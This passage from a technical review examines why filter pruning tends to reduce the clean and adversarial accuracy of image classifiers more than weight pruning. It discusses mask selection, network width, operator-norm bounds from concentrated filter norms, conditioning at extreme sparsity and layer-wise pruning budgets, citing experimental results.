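Having more possible masks helps only if the pruning method can distinguish good masks from bad ones. Merkle and colleagues compared masks chosen by magnitude with masks chosen at random, pruning every layer by the same share. The table gives the clean accuracy of their ResNet18 on Imagenette after ordinary training.

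| What goes | How it is chosen | 16× compression | 64× compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Magnitude | 85.24 | 81.77 |
| Weights | Random | 86.20 | 48.79 |
| Filters | Magnitude | 76.91 | 42.38 |
| Filters | Random | 80.35 | 61.51 |

At 64 times compression, pruning by magnitude works very well for single weights but worse than random selection for filters. Without a good selection rule, the freedom to place zeros anywhere is no advantage, since random weight pruning scored 13 points below random filter pruning. At 16 times compression, random weight pruning scored 6 points above random filter pruning. Neither network had a well-chosen mask, so that gap must have another cause, and the greater width of the weight-pruned network is an obvious candidate. The random results are noisy, though, since random kernel pruning scored higher at 64 times compression (64 percent) than at 32 times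 (40 percent).

The choice of mask matters under adversarial training too. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) reports that a small convolutional network for handwritten digits became much more robust with a selected weight mask than with a random one at the same density. Sehwag and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 VGG16 at 99 percent sparsity and measured robust accuracy of 34.1 percent with magnitude pruning and 41.7 percent with HYDRA's learned importance scores. Both methods choose from the same set of possible masks, yet the 7.6-point gap between them is as large as many of the gaps between weight and filter pruning in the 2024 benchmark.

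HYDRA's search also depends on good initial scores and enough data. It sets the initial scores in proportion to the trained weights. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores, the result at 90 percent sparsity was about 45 percent, worse than the 47.7 percent from magnitude pruning. In another test, at 99 percent sparsity, the search helped little with fewer than about 5,000 training images.

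When HYDRA pruned filters, its advantage over magnitude pruning fell from 3.3 points with half of them removed to 0.3 points with 90 percent removed. When it pruned weights, its advantage grew from 1.8 points at 90 percent sparsity to 7.6 points at 99 percent. This fits the idea that a good search helps more when there are more masks to choose from. But the network with 90 percent of its filters removed had only 18 percent clean accuracy, so there was little accuracy left for a better mask to preserve.

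Poor recovery after pruning may also explain HYDRA's low robust accuracy with half the filters. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues trained a half-width VGG16 from scratch, and it scored about seven points higher, though under a weaker PGD attack.

### Why robust training needs more capacity

An ordinary classifier only has to be right at each training image, while a robust one has to give the same answer throughout a box around each image. On CIFAR-10, that box has 3,072 dimensions. The boundary between two classes must avoid every box, so it usually has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Piras and colleagues point out that pruning makes such a boundary harder to describe because it leaves fewer weights.

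Sehwag and colleagues tested this by training VGG4, a network of 460,000 weights, from scratch at several sparsity levels. At 75 percent sparsity, the ordinarily trained network kept 92 percent of the dense version's clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks kept 79 percent of their robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 74 percent at 8/255. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly, but still faster than ordinary networks lost clean accuracy.

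That comparison changes both the training and the measure of accuracy, so it doesn't show how clean accuracy changes in the adversarially trained networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports clean and robust accuracy for the same conventional networks on Tiny-ImageNet. Between 50 and 95 percent weight sparsity, clean accuracy fell from 56.1 to 52.5 percent, a relative loss of 6 percent. Robust accuracy fell by 10 percent at a limit of 2/255 and by 11 percent at 4/255.

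Adversarially trained networks also have fewer weights close to zero. In *Sparsity Meets Robustness*, Dinh, Bertozzi and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet20 ten times with ordinary training and ten times with adversarial training. On average, 8.66 percent of the weights had a magnitude below 0.001 after ordinary training, compared with 3.64 percent after adversarial training. Kundu and colleagues show a similar difference in one layer of a ResNet18, and *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye and colleagues) shows one in VGG16 at three widths.

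This suggests that adversarial training makes a network use more of its weights, but the evidence is fairly weak. Pruning 90 percent of the weights removes far more than the near-zero ones in either network. A fixed threshold can also be misleading, because batch normalization lets a layer's weights grow or shrink together without changing its output. A network with larger weights overall would have fewer below 0.001 without being any harder to prune.

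### Pruned networks and small networks trained from scratch

Ye and colleagues compared two ways to produce a narrow network. They pruned filters from wide networks, and they adversarially trained networks of the same final width from scratch. The table shows their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10, where width 16 is a full ResNet18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

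| Width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 82.71 / 49.31 | n/a |
| 8 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 |

Pruning gave the better network at every width, by 0.4 to 3.6 points of robust accuracy. The comparison seems fair, since Ye and colleagues trained the small networks for 300 passes and doubled that if the loss was still falling. But at the smallest width, even the pruned network was 11.3 points less robust than the full one, so with either method, most of the loss at that width comes from the network being small.

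The widths in the table refer to filters, so a network of width 1 has about 1/256 of the full network's weights. Ye and colleagues' formula for filter pruning is also based on the number of filters, so Robust-ADMM's 90 percent in the 2024 benchmark may refer to filters too. If Ye and colleagues' code follows the formula, the weight-pruned network in their own comparison of the patterns had about 16 times as many weights as the filter-pruned one at the smallest size.

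Ye and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show that a small network can be large enough for a robust solution that training from scratch doesn't find. Their smallest network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers, reached 98.25 percent clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 11.35 percent on both clean and attacked images, the score a network gets by always predicting "1". When they instead pruned a network eight times as wide down to the same size, it reached 97.31 percent clean accuracy and 92.16 percent under attack.

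Almost every run failed across seven ways of setting the initial weights, several optimizers and ten random seeds. Copying initial weights from a larger network failed in six of seven attempts at the two smallest sizes. Inheriting trained weights seems to help. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) also concludes that inherited weights are important when pruning adversarially trained networks. Extra width may therefore matter most during training, and pruning can preserve part of its benefit.

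Weight-pruned networks also benefit from a dense start. In Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 tests, sparse networks trained from scratch had 45.6 percent robust accuracy at 90 percent sparsity, compared with 49.5 percent for HYDRA. At 99 percent sparsity, the figures were 24.6 and 41.7 percent.

### Width at a fixed number of weights

For the same number of weights, unstructured pruning leaves a wide network with fewer connections, while filter pruning leaves a narrower, fully connected one. Comparing the two without carefully chosen masks would measure the effect of width alone.

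*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) widened networks under ordinary training and removed enough weights to keep the total fixed. Accuracy improved with width up to a point, and over that range the gain was about as large as for dense networks whose parameter count grew with width. This supports width as a partial explanation for the advantage of weight pruning, at least for clean accuracy. There is no known equivalent study under adversarial training.

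The nearest robust evidence comes from dense networks of different shapes, and it is less favourable to width:

- *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that larger networks were more robust on CIFAR-10, but that deeper ones could do better for the same number of weights.
- *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found no substantial correlation between width and robustness on CIFAR-10. Networks with similar computing costs differed widely, depending on how they distributed width and depth across their three stages.
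- In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), narrowing either of the first two stages of a wide residual network reduced robustness. Narrowing the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 improved it, although narrowing that stage further to 2 hurt.

Where filters are removed therefore matters as well as how many. Removing the same share from every layer may narrow early stages that need their width while leaving unneeded filters in the last stage.

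Width can also affect clean and robust accuracy differently. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separated clean accuracy from perturbation stability, which measures how often a prediction stays the same under attack. With the same training settings, wider networks had better clean accuracy but worse stability, and they needed a stronger penalty for unstable predictions to make full use of their width. This suggests that a narrower network could lose clean accuracy while its predictions become more stable.

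Theory doesn't settle whether wider networks are more robust. Wu and colleagues derive that stability worsens with width, while *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) finds that width improves average robustness when a network has far more weights than training images. Average robustness differs from resistance to the worst perturbation, and a heavily pruned network may no longer have far more weights than training images. At 99 percent sparsity, a ResNet18 keeps roughly 110,000 of its about 11 million weights, which is about twice the number of CIFAR-10 training images (50,000).

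### Does filter pruning damage robustness in particular?

Mask freedom predicts only that filter pruning will do worse in general. The subset argument applies to both the ordinary and adversarial losses, so it gives no reason to expect robust accuracy to drop more than clean accuracy. The need for extra capacity does give such a reason, but it applies to any kind of pruning. To explain why filter pruning would be especially harmful to robust accuracy, one must also assume that removing filters reduces capacity more than removing the same number of individual weights.

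The 2024 benchmark can be used to test whether filter pruning damages robustness in particular. If it does, a smaller share of correctly classified images should survive the attack after filter pruning than after weight pruning. This share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, because an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies the unmodified version correctly. The table gives the share for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, calculated from Piras and colleagues' results.

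| Network | Method | Dense | Weights, 90% | Filters, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Robust-ADMM | 56.2% | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| ResNet18 | HARP | 60.9% | 54.4% | 53.4% |
| ResNet18 | PwoA | 60.9% | 54.4% | 37.4% |
| ResNet18 | TwinRep | n/a | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 55.7% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| VGG16 | HARP | 56.2% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 56.2% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| VGG16 | TwinRep | n/a | 55.5% | 55.3% |

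For every method except PwoA, which fine-tunes without adversarial examples, the weight-pruned and filter-pruned networks differ by at most 1.3 points. Where filter-pruned networks have lower robust accuracy, it is mostly because they classify fewer images correctly even without an attack. On SVHN, the same calculation for HARP and TwinRep gives changes ranging from a 0.9-point gain to a 2.8-point loss.

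Weight pruning itself lowers the share by 2 to 6 points for Robust-ADMM and HARP, as the capacity account predicts. Part of that drop may come from a shift in the balance between clean and robust accuracy, since HARP's ResNet18 gained 2 points of clean accuracy after weight pruning.

Narrowing did even less damage specific to robustness in Ye and colleagues' ResNets. The full network kept 59.6 percent of its correct answers under PGD, and the filter-pruned versions kept between 58.7 and 59.8 percent, even at a sixteenth of the width. Bai and colleagues and *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reported a faster loss of robust accuracy, but this could be a general effect of shrinking the model, since neither included a matching weight-pruned network.

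Fewer possible masks and less width can explain why filter pruning usually lowers both clean and robust accuracy more than weight pruning. Any additional loss in robust accuracy alone would need a cause that acts on the perturbation itself, such as larger operator norms, which would let a small change to the image grow more as it passes through the layers.

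## Concentrated filter norms as an explanation

A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a change in its input. If filter pruning left a network with larger operator norms than weight pruning does, the same perturbation would grow more on its way to the class scores, and robust accuracy could fall faster than clean accuracy. Melih Barsbey and colleagues develop this idea in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that filter pruning does little damage when a few filters hold most of a layer's weight, but that an attack can get a very strong response from those filters.

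### Prunable layers and large row sums

To measure how well a layer tolerates pruning, Barsbey and colleagues take a list of numbers $\theta$ and ask how much of it lies outside its $k$ largest entries. The list is $(q,k,\tau)$-compressible if

$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q}\le\tau$$

where $\theta_k$ is the same list with zeros in place of all but its $k$ largest entries by absolute value. The number $q$ sets how to measure total size. With $q=1$ it is the sum of the absolute values, and with $q=2$ it is the square root of the sum of squares. If both $k$ and $\tau$ are small, a few entries hold nearly everything.

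For filter pruning, the list has one number per filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of that filter's weights. These are the row sums of $|W|$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix with one filter in each row. If 26 of the 256 filters account for 90 percent of the total, then $k=26$ and $\tau=0.1$, and removing the other 230 should change the layer's output fairly little.

A second number, the spread $\beta$, compares the dominant entries with each other. The smallest of the $k$ largest entries is $1-\beta$ times the largest. The paper gives the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) as an example. If these are row sums, removing the two weakest filters takes the same fraction of the total from each layer, $\tau=2/14$. But $\beta$ is 0.8 for the first layer and 0 for the second, and their largest row sums are 10 and 6.

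The largest row sum matters because the usual perturbation limit lets an attacker change every input value by up to a fixed amount. A filter's output changes most when each input moves by that full amount in the direction of its weight's sign, and the change is then that amount times the filter's row sum. The largest row sum, written $\|W\|_\infty$, is therefore the layer's operator norm for this kind of perturbation.

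Compressibility doesn't depend on scale, since doubling every weight leaves $\tau$ and $\beta$ unchanged, but doubling every weight also doubles the operator norm. The bound therefore includes the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, as a measure of scale. For a layer with $h$ rows and $h$ columns,

$$\|W\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{1-\tau_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\tau_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

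In the list of row sums, $k_\nu$ rows dominate, $\beta_\nu$ is their spread, and $\tau_\nu$ is the share of the total that lies outside them. Within each row, $k_r$ and $\tau_r$ describe the weights, measured with $q=2$. If every row has only $k_r$ nonzero weights, $\tau_r$ is zero.

This bound follows from two inequalities. The $k_\nu$ dominant rows make up a share $1-\tau_\nu$ of the total, and each is at least $1-\beta_\nu$ times the largest, so the largest is at most $(1-\tau_\nu)/(k_\nu(1-\beta_\nu))$ times the total. The total is at most $(\sqrt{hk_r}+h\tau_r)\|W\|_F$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

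The upper bound on the operator norm rises when there are fewer dominant rows or more spread among them, and falls when each row has fewer large weights. Filter-level concentration and weight-level sparsity therefore have opposite effects on the bound.

### Four matrices with the same Frobenius norm

Four 4 by 4 matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 4, show how this works. All their nonzero entries are positive.

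| Matrix | Largest row sum | Value of the bound | Euclidean length of the output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One row of 2s, the rest 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| A single 2 in each row | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two entries of 1.41 in each row, as in 2:4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Compared with the all-ones matrix, putting all the weight into one row doubles the largest row sum, and putting a single 2 in each row halves it. If every input can change by up to 8/255, a single output can change by up to 0.25 with the one-row matrix, 0.13 with the all-ones matrix and 0.06 with a single 2 in each row.

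The bound is exact for three of the matrices. For the one-row matrix, the case that most resembles filter pruning, it is twice the true value because its second step allows for weight in all four rows when only one has any. A 4 by 4 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 4 cannot have a row sum above 8, so the bound of 16 is looser than the limit from the Frobenius norm alone. For a layer with 256 rows, when the dominant rows are equal and dense and the rest are empty, the bound is tighter than the Frobenius limit only when at least 17 rows are dominant.

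An upper bound also can't prove that a norm is large, so Barsbey and colleagues derive a lower bound, which is 1 for the all-ones matrix and 4 for the one-row matrix. Both bounds rise with concentration, but the true norm rises more slowly than the upper bound. If $k$ equal rows share all the weight, halving $k$ at a fixed Frobenius norm multiplies the true norm by 1.41 and the upper bound by 2.

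The result also depends on how we measure the output change. The last column of the table gives the largest Euclidean length of the whole output change when each input changes by at most 1. By that measure, the all-ones and one-row matrices are equally sensitive, because four output changes of 4 from the all-ones matrix have the same Euclidean length as the one-row matrix's single change of 8. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses this mixed norm and shows that it lies between the largest column length and the sum of all column lengths. Structural constraints that shorten the columns therefore lower the upper limit on sensitivity, so structure can improve robustness as well as reduce it.

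### Pruning changes the scale as well

In practice, pruning lowers the Frobenius norm instead of holding it fixed. Deleting three rows of the 4×4 all-ones matrix leaves the largest absolute row sum at 4 but cuts the Frobenius norm from 4 to 2. Fine-tuning would have to double every surviving weight to produce the row of 2s. Pruning alone can't raise the largest absolute row sum, because removing a weight never adds to its row's total.

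Filter pruning also removes the next layer's input channels. Suppose every layer of a network is a 4 by 4 matrix of ones. Removing half the filters throughout the network leaves 2 by 2 matrices with row sums of 2, while unstructured pruning that keeps four weights per layer, one in each row, leaves row sums of 1. With the same number of weights, filter pruning therefore leaves a larger operator norm, measured as the largest row sum, although both norms are below the dense layer's 4. Lower norms don't guarantee robustness, because the class scores shrink along with the perturbation's effect. Fine-tuning has to restore the gaps between scores, and the final norms depend on how it does so.

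For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, however, the relevant operator norm is the spectral norm. Deleting rows or columns can't raise this norm, but deleting a single weight can. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and setting the −1 to zero raises it to 1.62.

Batch normalization, which rescales each feature map after a convolution, makes weight norms harder to interpret. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limited the spectral norms of convolutions in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the norms of the following normalization layers rose in response. The combined norm of the two layers fell slightly at best, and robustness improved only slightly. Comparisons of pruned networks should therefore use the combined norm of each convolution and its normalization layer.

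### From one layer to the whole network

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Multiplying the layers' operator norms gives an upper limit, but a pessimistic one, because it assumes that each layer's most sensitive direction feeds straight into the next layer's. Barsbey and colleagues add a correction for how well neighbouring layers line up. For a fully connected network with $\lambda$ hidden layers, all equally compressible, the bound on the part before the final classifier is

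$$L\ \le\ \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda}\left[\frac{1-\tau_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\tau_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W^l\|_F\right]\ \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda-1}\tilde A(l)$$

The alignment term for layers $l$ and $l+1$ is

$$A(l)=\max_{D}\frac{\|W_k^{l+1}\,D\,W_k^{l}\|_\infty}{\|W^{l+1}\|_\infty\,\|W^{l}\|_\infty}+R$$

$W_k$ keeps only a layer's dominant rows. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks which units the activation function lets through, and the maximum is taken over all such matrices. The remainder $R$ vanishes as $\tau_\nu$ approaches zero. Each layer can belong to only one corrected pair, so $\tilde A(l)$ equals $A(l)$ for the best choice of non-overlapping pairs and 1 elsewhere.

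Alignment can cancel the effect of concentration. Two all-ones layers in a row have a combined norm of 4 × 4 = 16. Two one-row layers have norms of 8 each, but their combined norm is also 16 rather than 8 × 8 = 64, because the first layer's only active output enters the second layer through a single weight of 2. The alignment term is therefore 1/4. If the second layer's whole Frobenius norm is instead concentrated in one weight of 4 on that output, the combined norm is 32. This second case is closer to real filter pruning, which also removes the input channels that no longer carry a signal.

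For a two-class problem with the logistic loss, the bound leads directly to a limit on the damage an attack can do:

$$F_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ F+\epsilon\,L\,\|C\|_1$$

$F$ is the average loss on clean images, $F_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss under attack, $\epsilon$ the perturbation limit, $L$ the Lipschitz bound and $\|C\|_1$ the sum of the absolute weights in the final classifier. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\|C\|_1=1$, the loss can rise by at most 0.50 when $L=16$ and 1.00 when $L=32$. For comparison, a classifier that guesses has a loss of 0.69. This bound on the increase in loss does not directly predict robust accuracy.

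Barsbey and colleagues compared the bound with measured loss gaps for networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, using handwritten digits divided into 0–4 and 5–9. The correlation was 0.947, although the bound was about ten times the measured gap. This is good evidence that the bound ranks those networks correctly, but the experiment tested a different version of the theory, which uses singular values instead of row sums. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. If a few are much larger than the rest, a low-rank matrix can approximate it well. The networks differed in rank, not in how many filters dominated. Their operator norms rose with compressibility as predicted, but the alignment terms followed no consistent pattern.

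### Training networks to be prunable

In most of the paper's experiments, Barsbey and colleagues made networks more prunable during training and then attacked them without pruning. Their main tool was group lasso, which penalizes the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths and pushes whole rows towards zero. On CIFAR-10, they applied it to a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and reset each layer's Frobenius norm at every training step. Robust accuracy fell as the weight became more concentrated in a few rows, and so did the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. Because the Frobenius norm stayed fixed, overall weight growth can't explain the result.

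For ResNet18, Barsbey and colleagues used ordinary weight decay instead of resetting the norm, with a version of the penalty that ignores scale. As the penalty grew stronger, robust accuracy rose slightly and then fell. Standard group lasso gave a similar curve. It shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them, and Barsbey and colleagues think the shrinking helps at very low strengths, before the harm from concentration outweighs that benefit.

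The clearest results come from two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. They were fine-tuned with group lasso, which encouraged the weights of whole neurons (rows of the linear layers) to become small. The attack was AutoPGD with a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the ratio of the two, in percent.

| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10 | Swin on SVHN |
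|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 / 38.3 / 41.6 | 88.9 / 38.4 / 43.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 / 21.9 / 24.5 | 88.0 / 32.6 / 37.0 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 / 12.3 / 14.1 | 88.1 / 15.5 / 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 / 11.1 / 13.4 | 87.5 / 8.3 / 9.5 |

The Swin network lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 30 points of robust accuracy. A general loss of capacity would normally lower both, so this is strong evidence that concentration can damage robustness in particular. The gap between its attack loss and its clean loss also grew from 0.51 to 0.79.

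Barsbey and colleagues also found the effect in an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, tested at the full 8/255. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the relative effect of concentration about the same. Only half the images in each training batch were adversarial, so training entirely on adversarial images might control the operator norms better.

Two further tests examined networks reused for new tasks. In the first, a ResNet18 learned CIFAR-100 with the sparsity penalty, and a new linear classifier then used its frozen features for CIFAR-10. The new classifier was also less robust. The second test fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on captioned photographs and then used it to classify ImageNet pictures without training it on them. Robust accuracy again fell as the penalty increased. This was the paper's only robustness test on ImageNet,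 and it did not involve a pruned classifier.

### Shared directions and universal perturbations

If a few filters dominate, attacks on different images should exploit the same ones. Barsbey and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations, single patterns that cause mistakes on many images. They trained one set of fully connected networks with increasing row sparsity at a fixed Frobenius norm, and another set with increasing Frobenius norms and no sparsity penalty. Both changes made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only row sparsity made them more vulnerable to universal ones. The result was the same for a ResNet18.

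In the reverse test, training a ResNet18 against universal perturbations reduced the spread among its dominant filters considerably more than training against ordinary adversarial examples did. Both kinds of training used a single-step attack on a tenth of each batch. Together, these tests support shared sensitive directions better than a fall in robust accuracy does, because a general weakness wouldn't necessarily be the same for every image.

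The most direct evidence on those directions comes from low-rank networks. Barsbey and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks, one with a penalty that concentrated its singular values, and measured how closely 100 attacks aligned with the 20 most sensitive input directions. Attacks on the ordinary network used all 20 directions, while attacks on the compressible one used mainly a few. In one case, PGD aligned with the strongest direction by its sixth step. A black-box attack, which uses only the network's scores, reached the same direction after about 200 steps. These attacks had a Euclidean limit, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show that it also operates in pruned filters under the usual limit.

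Weight-level sparsity had the opposite effect in one experiment. The bound implies that sparser rows should offset row concentration. When Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute values of all weights to networks already trained with group lasso, the penalty compensated for the loss of robustness. It didn't help when the concentration was in the singular values, where the theory predicts no benefit. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to explaining why weight pruning reduces robustness less than filter pruning does. However, the networks were small digit classifiers, and the penalty also shrinks weights in general, which may account for some of the gain.

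### Filter pruning before and after fine-tuning

The theory mainly concerns how prunable a network is, and pruning can favour the networks it describes as vulnerable. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s, one ordinary and one trained with group lasso at a strength of 0.1. The pruned networks never matched the ordinary network's original clean or robust accuracy. But as the pruning ratio rose, the ordinary network lost accuracy quickly, while the group-lasso network kept much more of both. At high pruning ratios, the group-lasso network, whose filter norms were more concentrated, was therefore the more robust of the two.

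This makes sense because removing small filters changes little, while removing important ones destroys much of what the network computes. A user who plans to remove many filters may do better by accepting some concentration first. It also means the theory doesn't directly predict how two differently pruned versions of the same dense network will compare.

The concentrated network kept its advantage after fine-tuning. However, the faster loss of robust accuracy mentioned earlier was much less marked in the same pruned networks before fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate source of vulnerability and connect it with uneven norms. They don't report operator norms for these networks, so the cause could also be that a narrow network recovers clean accuracy more easily than robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning also stopped according to accuracy on clean images, a criterion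 that doesn't account for robustness.

The theory suggests two ways to reduce the damage. The first removes filters so that every layer loses the same share $\tau$ of its total row sum, rather than the same percentage of its filters, and tries different values of $\tau$ until the network reaches the target size. The second adds a training penalty on the variance of the norms among the largest 5 percent of each layer's filters. In the earlier example, this penalty would favour row sums of (6, 6, 1, 1) over (10, 2, 1, 1), which lowers the largest row sum without making the layer harder to prune.

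These changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. Part of the gain probably has little to do with operator norms, since uniform pruning can remove too much from one layer and block the whole network, as Barsbey and colleagues point out. A third intervention, a penalty on alignment between neighbouring layers, also improved the robustness of compressible networks, but the computation it requires still makes it somewhat impractical.

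### Conditioning at extreme weight sparsity

Unstructured pruning can also make a network fragile. Before the work on concentrated filters, Guo, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) that moderate sparsity improves robustness and excessive sparsity harms it. They proved that if random masks remove weights independently, an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity rises.

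The proof is less reassuring than the result suggests. The bound falls because random removal makes it more likely that every unit in the last hidden layer switches off. The network's output then no longer depends on the image at all, so a perturbation can't change it. Pruning methods also choose their masks instead of drawing them at random, and fine-tuning then changes the weights.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, attribute the damage at high sparsity to poor conditioning. A matrix's condition number $\kappa$ is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It limits how much a relative change in the input can grow:

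$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|}\le\kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}$$

Suppose a layer doubles signals in one direction and multiplies those in another by 0.1, so that $\kappa=20$. An image of length 1 in the weak direction produces an output of length 0.1, and a perturbation of only 0.05 in the strong direction changes the output by the same amount. Unstructured pruning can cause this problem by leaving some rows or columns nearly empty, which weakens useful signals without weakening the perturbation.

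This is a plausible mechanism, but the theorem meant to connect it with sparsity adds little. The theorem gives a lower bound on $\kappa(W)$ of half the local Lipschitz constant divided by $\|W\|$. For the single linear layer in the proof, the constant can't exceed $2\|W\|$, so the bound is never greater than 1, and $\kappa(W)$ is at least 1 for every matrix, dense or sparse.

An infinite condition number doesn't necessarily indicate fragility, either. The matrix with one nonzero row from the earlier example has three singular values of zero, so its condition number is infinite. After pruning deletes the three empty rows, the remaining 1 by 4 matrix has a single nonzero singular value and a condition number of 1, but it computes the same useful output. Any comparison of weight and filter pruning by condition number would have to specify which rows and columns to count.

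The experiments by Feng and colleagues show that a penalty on weight norms helps at high sparsity. On CIFAR-10, they pruned individual weights from WideResNet-28-10 with and without the penalty and tested with AutoAttack:

- At 90 percent sparsity, robust accuracy was 49.92 percent without it and 54.09 percent with it.
- At 95 percent sparsity, the figures were 45.61 and 53.54 percent.

The gain nearly doubled as sparsity rose, which one would expect if the penalty addressed a problem of extreme sparsity. But the penalty is the sum of $\log\|W_l\|_F^2$ over the layers, apart from a small constant. Halving all of a layer's weights lowers this penalty without changing the condition number. Feng and colleagues report that condition numbers stayed lower during training with their method, but the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better conditioning or from smaller weights.

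Their evidence that moderate sparsity raises robustness is also doubtful. They report that PGD accuracy rises from 68.68 percent in the dense network to 72.76 percent at 90 percent sparsity, but their main results give 57.63 percent for the same architecture and sparsity. The two experiments appear to use different adversarial training methods, but a 15-point gap needs more explanation.

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, control conditioning more directly. They train low-rank layers and penalize the condition number of each layer's small central matrix, so the penalty excludes directions that compression has already removed. They report less sensitivity to attacks with no loss of clean accuracy, but their results are for low-rank compression and may not carry over to unstructured sparsity.

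High weight sparsity doesn't always make a model fragile. In the 2024 benchmark, HARP's weight-pruned ResNet18 was as robust at 99 percent sparsity as at 90 percent, while Robust-ADMM's was clearly less robust at the higher sparsity. The outcome therefore depends on which weights remain and how training adjusts them.

### Operator norms in HARP and grouped kernel pruning

If operator norms are important, successful robust pruning methods should keep them low even when not designed to do so. Barsbey and colleagues checked this for HARP and for grouped kernel pruning, which is coarser than weight pruning but finer than filter pruning. They used each method's published code to prune a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the largest row sums in its layers. Both methods produced lower norms than their baselines.

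HARP's baseline removed weights uniformly from every layer and was trained on clean images, so adversarial training, the layer-wise budget or both could have caused the difference. Grouped kernel pruning is a better test. Its baseline was ordinary filter pruning, and neither version used adversarial training, so the lower norms must come from the pruning method. This fits the theory, but it's a single comparison and doesn't show that the lower norms caused any gain in robustness.

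Neither check compares filter pruning with weight pruning after the same adversarial training. Judging by the available accuracy figures, operator norms appear to matter less in adversarially trained networks. In the 2024 benchmark, weight-pruned and filter-pruned networks kept nearly the same share of their correct answers under AutoAttack, except with PwoA. If filter pruning had left much larger operator norms relative to the gaps between class scores, the filter-pruned networks' share should have fallen clearly, as it did in the Swin network. Adversarial fine-tuning probably prevents this relative increase in the norms by penalizing weights that amplify perturbations.

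PwoA's fine-tuning has no such safeguard. Larger operator norms could explain why its filter-pruned networks kept a much smaller share, but nobody has reported measuring them. Testing this would require matching the two networks by their remaining weights, combining each convolution with its batch normalization, and comparing the resulting norms with the gaps between class scores, before and after fine-tuning.

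## Layer-wise budgets and training methods that reduce the cost of filter pruning

Filter pruning requires choosing how many filters to remove from each layer, which ones to remove, and how to train the network before and after. In the 2024 benchmark, these choices changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as much as the choice between pruning weights and pruning filters did. The simplest budget, which has an obvious weakness, removes the same share of filters from every layer.

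### Bottlenecks under a uniform budget

Layers work in sequence, so a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one did not pass on. VGG16 has 64 filters in each of its first two layers and 512 in each of its last six. Removing 90 percent of the filters from every layer leaves 51 in each of those last six layers but only 6 in each of the first two, so the rest of the network receives only six feature maps from the image.

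Weight pruning has the same problem at higher sparsity. BCS-P (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2021), which trains a sparse network from the start, tends to produce a nearly uniform budget across layers. When Zhao and Wressnegger used it to remove 99.9 percent of VGG16's weights, only two of the 1,728 weights in the first layer remained, and the network did no better than guessing. Starting BCS-P from LAMP's uneven budget raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 10 percent to 43.77 percent on clean images and 30.34 percent under PGD.

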